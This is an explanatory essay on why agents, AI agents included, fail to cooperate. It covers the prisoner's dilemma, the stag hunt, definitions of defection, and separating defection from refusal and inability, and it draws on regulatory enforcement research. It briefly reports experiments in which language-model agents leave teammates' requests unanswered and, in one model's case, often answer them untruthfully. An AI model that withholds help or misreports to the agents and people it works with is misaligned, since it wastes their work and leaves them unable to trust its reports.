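# Agents that fail to cooperate: telling defection, refusal and inability apart, and deciding how long to try to restore cooperation

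## What does it mean for an agent to fail to cooperate?

Cooperation means doing one's part in an arrangement that leaves the participants better off together than if each acted alone. An agent is anything that chooses actions in light of its aims, including people, firms, states and AI systems. Economists, biologists, political scientists and computer scientists study why agents fail to cooperate when cooperation would benefit them. Much of their vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a cooperation problem as a situation in which agents could make themselves better off as a group but cannot easily do so. This description does not specify the cause of the difficulty, and there can be several.

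Suppose an AI agent is writing a report and needs a file that another agent on its team holds. It asks for the file, and an hour later it has received neither the file nor a reply. The teammate may be withholding the file to get something in exchange. It may have declined to work on the report at all. Or it may be unable to send the file, because it doesn't have permission to share it or did not understand the request. Exploitation, refusal and inability would all look the same to the agent that asked.

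*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents repeatedly fail to cooperate. Ten copies of one language model play for twenty rounds. Each copy always has two tasks, each task requires four out of a hundred pieces of information, and a public directory lists who holds which piece. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps its own copy. All ten are told to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A simple program that requests everything it lacks, sends whatever others request and immediately submits finished work completes about 204 tasks. Of the eight models tested, all from 2025, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 79 per cent of that figure. OpenAI's o3 managed 17 per cent, while the weaker o3-mini managed 50 per cent. With GPT-5-mini, fewer than half of the requests got a truthful answer. Newer models have since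 overtaken all eight, so the ranking is now of little use, but the experiment shows that AI agents can leave a teammate's request unanswered even when answering costs nothing and their instructions favour it.

### Temptation and mistrust

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves available to each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. If the player cares about someone else's welfare, the payoff includes that too. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of moves from which no player could gain by changing only its own move. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players.

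The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known case of a bad one. In 1950, the game theory researchers Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this type a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each of whom can go free by testifying against the other. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

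| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 5 is the temptation, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and the 0 is what the exploited cooperator gets. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so it doesn't have to guess what B will do. B can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Two agents that each hold a file the other needs would be in this position if sending a file used up scarce computing time, because each would do best to receive a file without sending one.

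Not every failure of cooperation is a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, a game that goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gives a hunter 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, 4 for hunting stag together, and 0 for hunting stag alone. A hunter who is certain that the partner will hunt stag does best by hunting stag too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each player gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. But a hunter who is certain that the partner will hunt hare should also hunt hare. The game therefore has two equilibria, and both hunters do better in the one where they hunt stag.

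The choice between them depends on trust. If a hunter thinks the partner will turn up with probability *q*, hunting stag is worth 4*q* on average, which beats the certain 3 only when *q* is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the chance is 50 per cent should therefore hunt hare. The same arithmetic supports David Hume's remark, which Skyrms also recalls, that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If the stag hunt needs ten people, and each hunter thinks each of the other nine is 95 per cent likely to turn up, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine turn up is 63 per cent. That is below the threshold, so all ten hunt hare even though they largely trust one another.

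The same observed act, staying away from the joint task, can come from greed in the prisoner's dilemma and from doubt about the other player in the stag hunt. Certainty that the other player will cooperate removes the reason to defect in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When the agents will meet again

The argument for defection in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the game being played once. Teammates, trading partners and neighbouring states usually deal with each other again, so each can respond later to what the other did. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. A much harsher strategy is permanent retaliation, which game theorists also call "grim" or "trigger", where a player cooperates until the other defects once, then defects in every later round.

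Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that another round follows. Two players who both use permanent retaliation get 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). A player who defects at the start gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating does at least as well when *w* is one half or more, which means an expected length of at least two rounds. Against tit-for-tat, a player can also defect once and then return to cooperating. This brings 5 and then 0 in the first two rounds, instead of 3 and 3, so it does better than steady cooperation when *w* is below two thirds. Tit-for-tat is a milder threat, so it deters defection only when the expected relationship is somewhat longer, at least three rounds with these payoffs.

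The threat of punishment can't sustain cooperation if both players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then gains them nothing, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people rarely reason back that far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of fixed length much as they play games without a known end, except in the last few rounds.

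Even with an open future, repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The folk theorem implies that if the players give enough weight to the future, a repeated prisoner's dilemma has equilibria with any amount of mutual cooperation, from none to all of the time. Constant defection by both sides is always an equilibrium. Skyrms uses an example to connect the repeated prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt. The players have only two strategies, permanent retaliation and constant defection, and *w* is 0.6. With the payoffs in the table above (Skyrms uses slightly different ones, with the same outcome), two retaliators average 7.5 each and two constant defectors 2.5 each. When a defector meets a retaliator, the defector gets 6.5 and the retaliator 1.5. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to itself, as in a stag hunt. The prospect of future dealings removes the temptation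 to exploit a retaliator, but each player still has to trust the other to cooperate. An agent that withholds cooperation at the start of a long relationship may therefore only doubt that the others will reciprocate, and have no wish to exploit them.

All of this assumes that agents do what they intend to do and correctly observe what others have done. Errors of either kind are called noise. A network fault may have lost the file after the teammate sent it, which is an error in carrying out the action, or the file may have arrived in a folder that the asking agent never checked, which is an error in observing it. With noise, an agent's observations are only evidence of what the other agent intended, and a single error can make two agents playing tit-for-tat take turns retaliating.

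### Turner's definition of defection

In the games above, "defect" is just the label of a move. Someone has to decide which move gets the label, and outside the textbook examples that can be hard. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has proposed a general test. It needs two inputs. One is a strategy profile *s*, a statement of what every player is doing or is expected to do. The other is a set of weights α, none of them negative, which fix how much each player's payoff counts towards the good of the group. Player *i* defects by switching to an action *a* if both of these hold while everyone else stays put:

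- Personal gain: Pᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > Pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ). The player's own payoff goes up.
- Social loss: Σⱼ αⱼPⱼ(a, s₋ᵢ) < Σⱼ αⱼPⱼ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ). The weighted total for the group goes down.

In the prisoner's dilemma with equal weights, a player who abandons mutual cooperation raises their own payoff from 3 to 5 and lowers the total from 6 to 5. Both conditions for defection hold, as they should. More awkwardly, they also hold when a player who has been cooperating with a defector stops, since that player's payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the total falls from 5 to 2. Judged one round at a time, a victim who retaliates in self-defence is therefore defecting, just like the exploiter.

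In the stag hunt, switching to hare counts as defection when the probability that the partner will hunt stag is between three eighths and three quarters, even if the hunter switches purely out of caution. Above three quarters, the hunter has nothing to gain by switching, and is worse off for it if the partner is sure to hunt stag. Below three eighths, the group does better on average if the hunter switches.

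Defection in this sense can occur only where agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching page *Mixed Motive Settings* calls these cases mixed-motive. It distinguishes them from fully cooperative settings, where whatever is good for one agent is equally good for the others, and from fully competitive ones. No agent can gain while the group loses if all agents have the same payoff, and the group cannot lose at all if the payoffs are weighted equally and always add up to the same sum.

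The definition is a clear and useful account of exploitation, but it leaves out much of what it means to fail to cooperate, including breaking an agreement. Suppose two colleagues agree that neither will edit a shared document before noon, and one of them edits it at eleven and improves it for both. That colleague has broken the agreement but has not defected, because an action that makes nobody worse off cannot meet the second condition. The definition also doesn't settle which profile to start from when people disagree about what they agreed to. If one hunter believes the party agreed to hunt stag and another believes it agreed on nothing, they will start from different profiles and may disagree about whether anyone defected.

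Turner's definition takes as given how much weight each player's payoff gets, but players can disagree about what terms are fair. Armen Alchian and John Williams did so in 1950, when they played a game for Flood and Dresher that paid Williams more than Alchian if both cooperated. Alchian thought Williams should accept an occasional defection to even out their winnings. Williams thought they should obviously both cooperate throughout, and he defected to get Alchian to cooperate again. Each could regard his own defections as reasonable, and whether Alchian was exploiting Williams or bargaining with him depends on the weights. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) treats this kind of disagreement as an obstacle to cooperation in its own right, because parties who all want a deal may hold different principles for choosing among the deals that would benefit everyone.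 The problem arises in bargaining between parties in unequal positions, which describes most real negotiations, but not in simple social dilemmas with one obvious cooperative outcome.

Some failures to cooperate benefit nobody, and the missing file may well be one. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, an agent's own revenue depends only on the tasks it submits, so it gains nothing by withholding information, and the first condition for defection isn't met. If the agents instead adopt the aim in their instructions, the revenue of the whole system, they all have the same payoff, and defection is impossible by definition. No agent defects on either reading, yet the ten copies of o3 produced less than a fifth of what they could have.

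Groups can also fail when no member refuses a request. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 language models on 65 tasks in which each group member held only part of the evidence. The groups reached the right answer 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent given all the evidence. No member benefited from a wrong answer. The agents settled early on the evidence they already shared and did not recognise that others might know something they had not yet mentioned.

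## What separates an agent that defects from one that refuses and one that cannot cooperate?

Two questions are enough to sort most failures to cooperate: whether the agent could do its part if it tried and, if so, whether it has accepted the arrangement. An agent that could not do its part is unable to cooperate. An agent that could, but has not accepted the arrangement, is refusing. An agent that could, and has accepted the arrangement, but chooses to gain at the others' expense is defecting. No standard text defines these three categories under these names, though Kagan and Scholz's three kinds of law-breaking firm, from the study of regulation, come close.

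The teammate that never sent the file could be unable, refusing or defecting, and the agent that asked for it would see the same empty folder in each case. If the teammate has no permission to share the file, it is unable, because it can't send the file however hard it tries. If it has permission but neither it nor its operator ever agreed to work on the report, it is refusing, and doing so silently because it ignores the request. If it joined the report team and uses the material the others send, but keeps its own file back to save computing time, it is defecting.

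Ability comes first because an agent's consent makes no difference while it cannot act. An agent can be both unable and unwilling. The teammate who lacked permission might have kept the file even with it, and nobody will find out until someone grants it. The test therefore identifies the obstacle to deal with first, and there may be another.

The word "tried" needs limits. If the teammate could get permission by sending one message to an administrator, then trying includes sending that message, and the teammate is able. If the administrator takes a week to answer and the report is due tomorrow, the teammate is unable to cooperate on that report. Cost is harder to deal with than time. A factory that could meet a pollution limit only by borrowing heavily may say that it can't afford the equipment, while its neighbours say that it won't pay. Both descriptions fit the same facts, and the parties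 can't classify the factory until they settle how much sacrifice the arrangement may demand.

An agent can accept an arrangement without explicitly agreeing to it, by taking part in it or by taking benefits it could have left alone. A household that draws water from a well its neighbours maintain, and does none of the maintenance, is defecting. If the same household never agreed to pay for a street lamp and declines to pay, it is refusing, because it can't avoid the light. If unavoidable benefits counted as acceptance, anyone could turn a stranger into a defector by doing them a favour they hadn't asked for.

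Whether an agent has defected does not depend on its motive. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, separates two reasons to defect, greed and fear. Both are present in the prisoner's dilemma, only fear in the stag hunt, and only greed in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A hunter who promises to hunt stag, then doubts the partner and leaves for a hare, secures a payoff of 3 and may leave the partner with nothing. The hunter has defected, even if they would much rather have caught the stag.

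### Five kinds of inability

An agent may be unable to cooperate because it lacks understanding, information, skill, resources or the power to commit. Any of these could explain the missing file.

| What the teammate lacks | Why the file does not arrive |
|---|---|
| Understanding | It takes the request for a message meant for another agent. |
| Information | It knows that it should send the file but not where to send it. |
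| Skill | It cannot convert the file into a format that the other agent can open. |
| Resources | It has no permission to share the file, or no computing time left. |
| Power to commit | The team accepts only files that will stay unchanged, and the teammate's operator may edit this one at any time. |

An agent that lacks information usually knows what it is missing and can ask for it, but one that lacks understanding may not realise that anything is missing. The groups of language models that Li and colleagues tested had the second problem, because their members did not recognise that others might have unshared facts.

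An agent's ability to cooperate can also depend on its partner. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for two untrained copies. Each trained model could follow its own country's rule and would presumably have done well beside another driver trained on the same rule, but neither had the information that its partner followed a different one.

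In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli distinguishes an agent's capabilities, which are what it is able to do, from its propensities, which are its tendencies to do one thing rather than another. Inability is a lack of capability, while refusal and defection reflect an agent's propensities. Tilli also warns that in experiments, a language model that is bad at pursuing goals may make moves that look like cooperation or defection without any strategic intention behind them.

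### Related divisions in other fields

Biologists who study the evolution of cooperation model a close counterpart to refusal. In a public goods game, each participant may put one unit into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by some factor and divides it equally among all participants, including those who put in nothing. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games* describes a version with a third option, in which players called loners stay out of the game and live on a small fixed income.

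Suppose groups have up to five members, the factor is 3 and a loner's income is 1. Five contributors make a net gain of 2 each, and five defectors get nothing. If one of the five defects, the defector gets 2.4 and each contributor 1.4, so defection spreads in a population of contributors. Once defectors are common, loners earn more than players and multiply. Groups then become small because few players take part. In a group of two, each unit returns 1.5 to the player who contributed it, so a player gains by contributing whatever the other does, and contributors become common again. The three types replace one another in an endless cycle, and experiments have confirmed the oscillations, according to EvoLudo.

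In this model, refusal and defection have nearly opposite effects on cooperators. A defector takes a share of the pot, whereas a loner takes nothing and, by staying away, helps to create the small groups in which cooperation recovers. The benefit is limited, because over a full cycle all three types average only the loner's income. The model also has no players who are unable to contribute, and a willing contributor who finds no partner has to take the loner's income, as if it had opted out. Nor do loners ever hold anything the others need. The teammate does harm by staying out, because the report can't go ahead without the teammate's file.

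Computer scientists face a similar problem in networks of machines with many owners. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, built a backup service whose members store copies of one another's files. They sorted the machines, or nodes, into three classes. Altruistic nodes follow the agreed procedure even when breaking it would pay. Rational nodes break it if and only if they gain by doing so. Byzantine nodes may do anything for any reason. They include nodes that have crashed, been misconfigured or been hacked, and nodes whose owners enjoy harming others.

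The Byzantine class thus includes both nodes that are unable to cooperate and nodes that are malicious. This suited the designers, who wanted a service that would work without anyone diagnosing why a node fails. It does so as long as no more than (*n* − 2)/3 of the *n* nodes are Byzantine (three in a network of eleven), even if all the others are selfish. Selfish nodes that conspire also count as Byzantine, because the model of a rational node does not cover conspiracies. Refusal has no class of its own. Aiyer and colleagues note that rational nodes will refuse to join a service that leaves them worse off, and they require the designer to prevent this.

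In the backup service, silence was harder to handle than false messages. If a node promises in a signed message to store a file and later returns the wrong data, other nodes can prove that it broke its promise. If it sends nothing, the node that was waiting can complain, but no other node can tell whether the complaint is true. At the lowest level of the system, nodes therefore stop serving any node that fails to send an expected message, without deciding who was at fault, so they treat a crashed machine the same way as a cheating one. This is workable when a trusted authority decides who may join and the designers can make participation worthwhile, but few firms or states deal with each other under such conditions.

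Hammond and colleagues instead sort failures by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination is a failure among agents with the same goal. Conflict is a failure among agents whose goals partly differ, and includes any outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. Collusion is cooperation that others have good reason not to want, as when sellers fix prices. These terms describe what happened to a group, so they do not identify which member failed or why. For example, two agents with the same goal may miscoordinate because one lacks information or skill. The three categories exclude failures that come from incompetence rather than from the pursuit of objectives, which Hammond and colleagues discuss separately under "risk factors".

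The most systematic list of causes deals with rational agents, meaning agents that choose whatever gives them the highest expected payoff. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, sets out to explain why such agents would ever end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some other possible outcome. (AGIs are hypothetical AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level.) There are three main causes:

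- Private information. Country A attacks because it thinks that Country B will probably give in, and B cannot or will not prove how strong it is.
- Inability to commit. Two countries would rather draw lots for a holy site than fight over it, but nothing would hold the loser to the result.
- Miscoordination. Each side commits itself to a demand without knowing what the other has committed to, and the demands turn out to be incompatible.

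DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, divide miscoordination into pure coordination failures, where both agents prefer the same outcome but fail to reach it, and bargaining problems, such as chicken, where they prefer different outcomes. Clifton also allows for agents that do not see conflict as a loss, either because they value harming the other side or because they would rather punish that side forever than accept a settlement they dislike.

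Clifton argues informally, by elimination, that the list is complete. Suppose that all agents know one another's payoffs, can make binding promises that depend on what the others do, and can draw lots together. A theorem then guarantees that at least one equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one agent without being worse for another. So if a game has no efficient equilibrium, at least one of these conditions is missing. If it has one but the agents don't reach it, they have either settled on a worse equilibrium, like two hunters who both hunt hare, or guessed wrongly about each other's strategies. The one other possibility, which Clifton considers implausible, is that an agent avoids cooperating because it fears that the others punish cooperators.

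The argument is persuasive for rational agents, which by assumption never misunderstand the game and can always work out their best move, but most real agents are not like that. The category of private information also includes both an agent that cannot reveal its strength, which is inability, and one that prefers not to, which is closer to refusal. The most awkward problem for the three-way division is that Clifton's standard example of inability to commit is the prisoner's dilemma, the game from which defection takes its name.

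### Borderline cases

If Clifton is right about the prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners would gladly sign a contract to cooperate, and they defect only because no such contract is available. They are still defecting rather than unable to cooperate, because cooperation requires only that each stay silent, and each can do that without a contract. An inability to commit makes an agent unable to cooperate only when its part includes a promise that others can rely on. Suppose Country B is growing stronger, and its neighbour A will keep the peace only if B guarantees never to use that strength. B's government may promise this sincerely and still have no way to bind its successors, so B is unable to do its part. A could refrain from attacking but attacks anyway, so it is refusing peace on the only terms that B can offer.

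DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a device that would supply the missing power by committing its owner to cooperate if and only if the other player's device would cooperate in return. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players with such devices get 3 each, and a player whose device always defects gets 1 instead of 5. This removes the temptation to defect without changing anyone's preferences. A player that could use such a device but declines can no longer blame its defection on the lack of a contract.

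When a conditional cooperator retaliates against a defector, it is refusing, though this can look like defection. It accepted the arrangement on the condition that the other side did its part, and it no longer accepts the arrangement while that condition fails. Its retaliation may still look selfish to an observer. It also counts as defection under Turner's definition when applied to a single round, because the agent is able to continue cooperating and once accepted the arrangement.

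Retaliation can look like exploitation in a single round because tit-for-tat responds one round late. If A plays tit-for-tat and B defects once before returning to cooperation, A defects while B is cooperating. A gets 5 in that round and B gets 0, as if A were exploiting B. Over the two rounds, however, each has received 5, so A has only made up its loss. If A defects again while B continues to cooperate, A moves ahead by 5 each time, which is exploitation because A no longer has a loss to make up.

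The same conduct can fit two descriptions, as it did when two colleagues, Alchian and Williams, played a hundred rounds of a game for Flood and Dresher in 1950. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* gives the payoffs, with Alchian's first in each cell.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

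Alchian at first expected both of them to defect, while Williams soon tried to cooperate. After about ten rounds both mostly cooperated, except when Alchian periodically defected and Williams defected in response. In all, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. In the log he kept during play, Williams called Alchian "a shady character" and an opportunist, in effect accusing him of defecting, but Alchian thought he was correcting an unfair split.

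Both men had a defensible standard of fairness. When both cooperate, Williams gets twice as much as Alchian, which supports Alchian's view if fairness means equal totals. But mutual defection gives Williams 0.5 and Alchian nothing, so cooperation brings each of them 0.5 more, and Williams has the better case if fairness means equal gains. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, later suggested a "split-the-difference principle" for fixing payments in two-person bargains. If the difference to be split is the gain over mutual defection, steady cooperation already splits it evenly.

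Alchian's remedy was also expensive. To equalise their winnings, he would have had to defect in one round out of five while Williams cooperated throughout, giving each an average of 0.6 per round. Each of those defections would have brought Alchian 0.5 more than cooperating and cost Williams 2. Under Turner's definition, such a move counts as defection unless Alchian's payoff has at least four times the weight of Williams's. If the game had allowed payments, both could have cooperated in every round and Williams could have paid Alchian 0.25 each time, leaving each with 0.75 per round.

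Baumann points out that one agent may regard an outcome as fair and cooperative while another regards it as exploitation, even when both can see all the payoffs. In such cases there is no single answer to whether an agent accepted the arrangement, because the two sides accepted different ones. Alchian defected about once every three rounds on Williams's terms, but many of those moves were part of a fair deal on Alchian's own terms. The end of the game is easier to judge. Both men cooperated from round 83 to round 98. Alchian, who had worried about starting to defect too late, defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100. These moves were defections in the ordinary sense, because by then each man was trying to get ahead of the other.

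An agent may be unable to cooperate now because it chose not to learn the necessary skill earlier. A firm might join a scheme for sharing warnings about cyberattacks, read everyone else's warnings for two years and never train its staff to write one. When an attack comes, the firm cannot produce a usable warning, and no threat will give it the skill in time. It is now unable to cooperate, but it was defecting during those two years, because it could have trained its staff and instead took the benefits while saving the expense. Its inability matters when deciding what to expect from it today, and its earlier defection matters when deciding whether it owes the other members anything.

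Motivation can also affect skill. Baumann suggests that AI agents with a strong motive to reach agreements might learn good bargaining strategies in training without further help, while malicious agents may never use the bargaining methods that designers give them. An unskilled agent may therefore be uninterested, but it can just as easily have lacked opportunity.

### When refusal is justified

Of the three categories, only refusal is often defensible. Cooperation, by definition, leaves participants better off than if each acted alone. If joining an arrangement would leave an agent worse off, the arrangement is not cooperation for that agent, and refusing to join is not a failure. Aiyer and colleagues assume this when they make the designer responsible for ensuring that agents benefit from joining.

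An agent may also have good reason to refuse an arrangement that would benefit it. The members of a price-fixing ring all gain by overcharging their customers. A seller that stays out is refusing to cooperate with the ring, and most people would want it to refuse. The same applies to an AI agent that declines to help other agents hide their mistakes from the people who supervise them.

A state or company that stays out of a declaration on AI safety is a more debatable case. It may think that the text is too weak to be worth signing, that the commitments would burden it more than its rivals, or that the other signatories won't keep their word. It may also want to keep its freedom while others restrain themselves. Staying out for any of these reasons is refusal if it could carry out the commitments, whether or not the reason is justified. It defects if it signs and then ignores the commitments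 to get ahead of the others, or if it stays out but takes something the signatories provide for one another, such as warnings about dangerous incidents, and gives nothing back.

Refusing can also be a way to exert pressure. An agent that holds something nobody else can supply may decline reasonable terms to get better ones, and the others may find it hard to tell this from a sincere objection. How an agent refuses also matters, because teammates who aren't told at once that it won't send a file will keep waiting for it when they could be looking elsewhere.

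### What the categories leave out

The two questions can be answered for every agent, but not all agents that are able to cooperate and have accepted the terms are defectors when they fail to. Some made a slip, which is noise. Others sincerely read the terms differently, as Alchian did. The copies of o3 in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues are harder to classify, because they could do their part and gained nothing by failing to do it. A lack of understanding is a plausible explanation, but until someone finds the cause, leaving such a case unclassified is better than calling it defection because nothing else fits.

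A spiteful agent, which may accept a loss to hurt others, also falls outside the categories if payoffs measure only money, because it gains nothing and so does not meet Turner's first condition. If payoffs include everything the agent cares about, the harm itself is a gain, and the agent defects. Cooperation can also fail without any agent failing, as when the two driving models each followed the rule they had learned and the ambulance still could not get through.

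All three categories describe an agent in one situation at one time. Tilli points out that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, and both ability and acceptance can change within a day. Calling an agent "a defector" predicts that it will keep defecting, which a single failure does not establish. A large agent can be hard to classify even at a single moment. A government may sign a treaty in good faith while its legislature refuses to fund it and its inspectors lack the training to apply it. Whether that state is cooperating, refusing or unable depends on which part of it has to act next.

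## What does it cost to misjudge the cause?

An agent that misjudges why another failed to cooperate will often choose the wrong response. Suppose a teammate didn't send a file because it lacks permission to share it. Cutting its computing time as punishment harms it without producing the file. If the teammate has permission but is holding back to save computing time, to the team's detriment, offering technical help wastes the helper's effort and shows the teammate that it can hold back without penalty.

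| Why the file is missing | Response that fits | What the other responses do |
|---|---|---|
| Defection | A penalty for keeping the file back, or a reward for sending it | Help gives the teammate more to exploit. New terms reward it for holding out. |
| Refusal | Better terms, or accepting the refusal and looking elsewhere | Help does not touch the objection. A penalty may harden it. |
| Inability | Permission, information, training, more time or an easier task | A penalty may take away resources the teammate needs. New terms that still require the file change nothing. |

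Penalties and rewards work on defectors by changing their payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fine of more than 2 for defecting, or a reward of more than 2 for cooperating, makes cooperation the better move whatever the other player does. Neither changes the choice of a player who cannot cooperate, and the fine leaves that player poorer.

Sometimes it is best to leave a refuser alone, because a fine large enough to make it join may push it into an arrangement that leaves it worse off. If the refuser has an objection that the others can accommodate, they should offer better terms. If they can't accommodate it, accepting the refusal early saves them time.

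### A worked example

The agent waiting for the file doesn't know the cause, so it has to weigh each response against all three possibilities. In this example, the agent puts the chance that its teammate is defecting at 30 per cent, that it is refusing at 20 per cent and that it is unable to send the file at 50 per cent. The table shows what the team gains from each response minus what it loses, compared with doing nothing. All the numbers are invented.

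| Response | Defector (0.3) | Refuser (0.2) | Incapable (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | −4 | −1 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Penalise | 6 | −3 | −5 | −1.3 |
| Renegotiate | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1.3 |

The expected value of helping is 0.3 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.5 × 8 = 2.6. The same calculation gives lower values for penalising and renegotiating, so the agent should help. If new evidence changes the probabilities to 0.71 for defection, 0.16 for refusal and 0.13 for inability, penalising is worth about 3.1, renegotiating 1.5 and helping −2.0, so the agent should penalise.

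The loss from misjudging the cause is the difference between the payoff of the best response to the actual cause and the payoff of the response chosen. Penalising an incapable teammate brings −5 when helping would have brought 8, a loss of 13. Helping a defector loses 10, and penalising a refuser loses 8. Under the original probabilities, an agent that always knew the cause would average 6.8 (0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 8). An agent that has to guess averages 2.6, so finding out the cause before acting would be worth up to 4.2.

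Acting on the most likely cause can be a mistake. If the probabilities are 0.5 for defection, 0.2 for refusal and 0.3 for inability, renegotiating is worth 1.5, penalising 0.9 and helping 0.2. Renegotiating is the best choice even though refusal is the least likely cause, because with these numbers renegotiating never does harm. Even when the agent is 71 per cent sure of defection, renegotiating becomes the better choice if the harm from penalising an incapable teammate is more than about 17.5 instead of 5. An irreversible penalty, such as deleting the teammate, could easily do that much harm.

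### Three kinds of law-breaking firm

The political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz found the same problem among people who enforce the law on businesses. In the late 1970s, they and their assistants interviewed American inspectors of food, workplaces, nursing homes and air pollution, along with managers of regulated firms. They heard three explanations of why firms break the law, and each implied a different job for the regulator.

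Some people saw firms as amoral calculators, which break a rule whenever they expect to gain more than the penalty would cost them. The regulator should then act as a policeman, with frequent inspections and heavy fines. Others saw firms as political citizens, which usually obey but resist rules they consider unreasonable. The regulator then needs to act more like a politician, explaining the rule, listening to objections and changing the rule if the firm has a point. A third view was that firms break rules through incompetence. Their managers may want to obey but fail to supervise their staff or not know what the law requires. They need a consultant to show them how to comply.

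The calculator is close to a defector, and the incompetent firm is a clear case of inability. Political citizens match refusers less closely. An agent can decline to join a team, but a firm can't opt out of the law, and it may benefit from its competitors' obedience while it objects. A manager may also break a rule for money and then invent a principled objection to excuse it.

Kagan and Scholz argued that enforcement based on only one of these explanations backfires when the cause is a different one. Heavy fines can turn a firm with a reasonable complaint into an organised opponent, while patient advice gives a calculating firm more time to break the law. Even so, inspectors may have reasons not to sort firms by cause. One official responsible for nursing homes told inspectors to treat every visit as a potential prosecution, because a change of staff could turn a good home into a bad one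 within weeks.

These interviews show how regulators and managers thought, but not how common each kind of firm was. Kagan and Scholz did not claim that their sample was representative, and for some industries it included only two firms. Other researchers shared their interest in offenders' motives. *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and Van Rooij, 2026) traces much of the research on why firms comply, and on styles of enforcement, to criminology.

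### Starting gently and escalating

A regulator that can't tell which kind of firm it faces can still try its responses in a sensible order. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator begins with persuasion and, if the firm still does not comply, escalates to a warning letter, then civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally revocation. Once the firm complies, the regulator stops escalating and forgives the earlier breach. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there.

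This is a version of tit-for-tat. Ayres and Braithwaite build on a model by Scholz in which the regulator and the firm play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They reach the same recommendation from fieldwork on what motivates managers. Braithwaite and colleagues watched nursing home inspections and found managers who cared mainly about profit, managers who cared mainly about residents, and many who cared about both. Some made expensive improvements where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Treating such people as cheats can destroy the goodwill that made them comply. One administrator praised an inspection team by contrasting it with another agency, whose nurses "always assume the worst".

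A regulator that starts harshly also gets less information. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, inspectors who arrived as tough enforcers learned little, while friendly ones got tip-offs. In coal mines, safety directors would take an inspector aside, say that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point out where to find the evidence. An inspector who assumes that everyone in a firm is a defector may never hear from employees who could prove who is defecting.

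The intermediate steps matter because an agency may be unable to use its most severe penalty. If its only option is to shut a television station down, it will not do so over a minor breach, and the station knows this. Smaller penalties make the threat believable. They also discourage stalling if they keep rising. A firm may find it profitable to negotiate for months even when complying would cost less than the eventual fine, because negotiation postpones the expense and may win concessions. A rising penalty eventually makes that delay unprofitable.

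The harm done by starting gently depends on how many defectors there are and how often the regulator meets them. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would obey as long as the authorities punished the 5 per cent. If those figures are roughly right, starting with persuasion does little harm, provided that the regulator then punishes firms that exploit it. But persuasion fails against a profit-seeking offender whom the regulator will never meet again, such as a smuggler passing through a foreign country once. It also fails against the few owners who would rather lose their business than obey, and who can be stopped only by closing the business.

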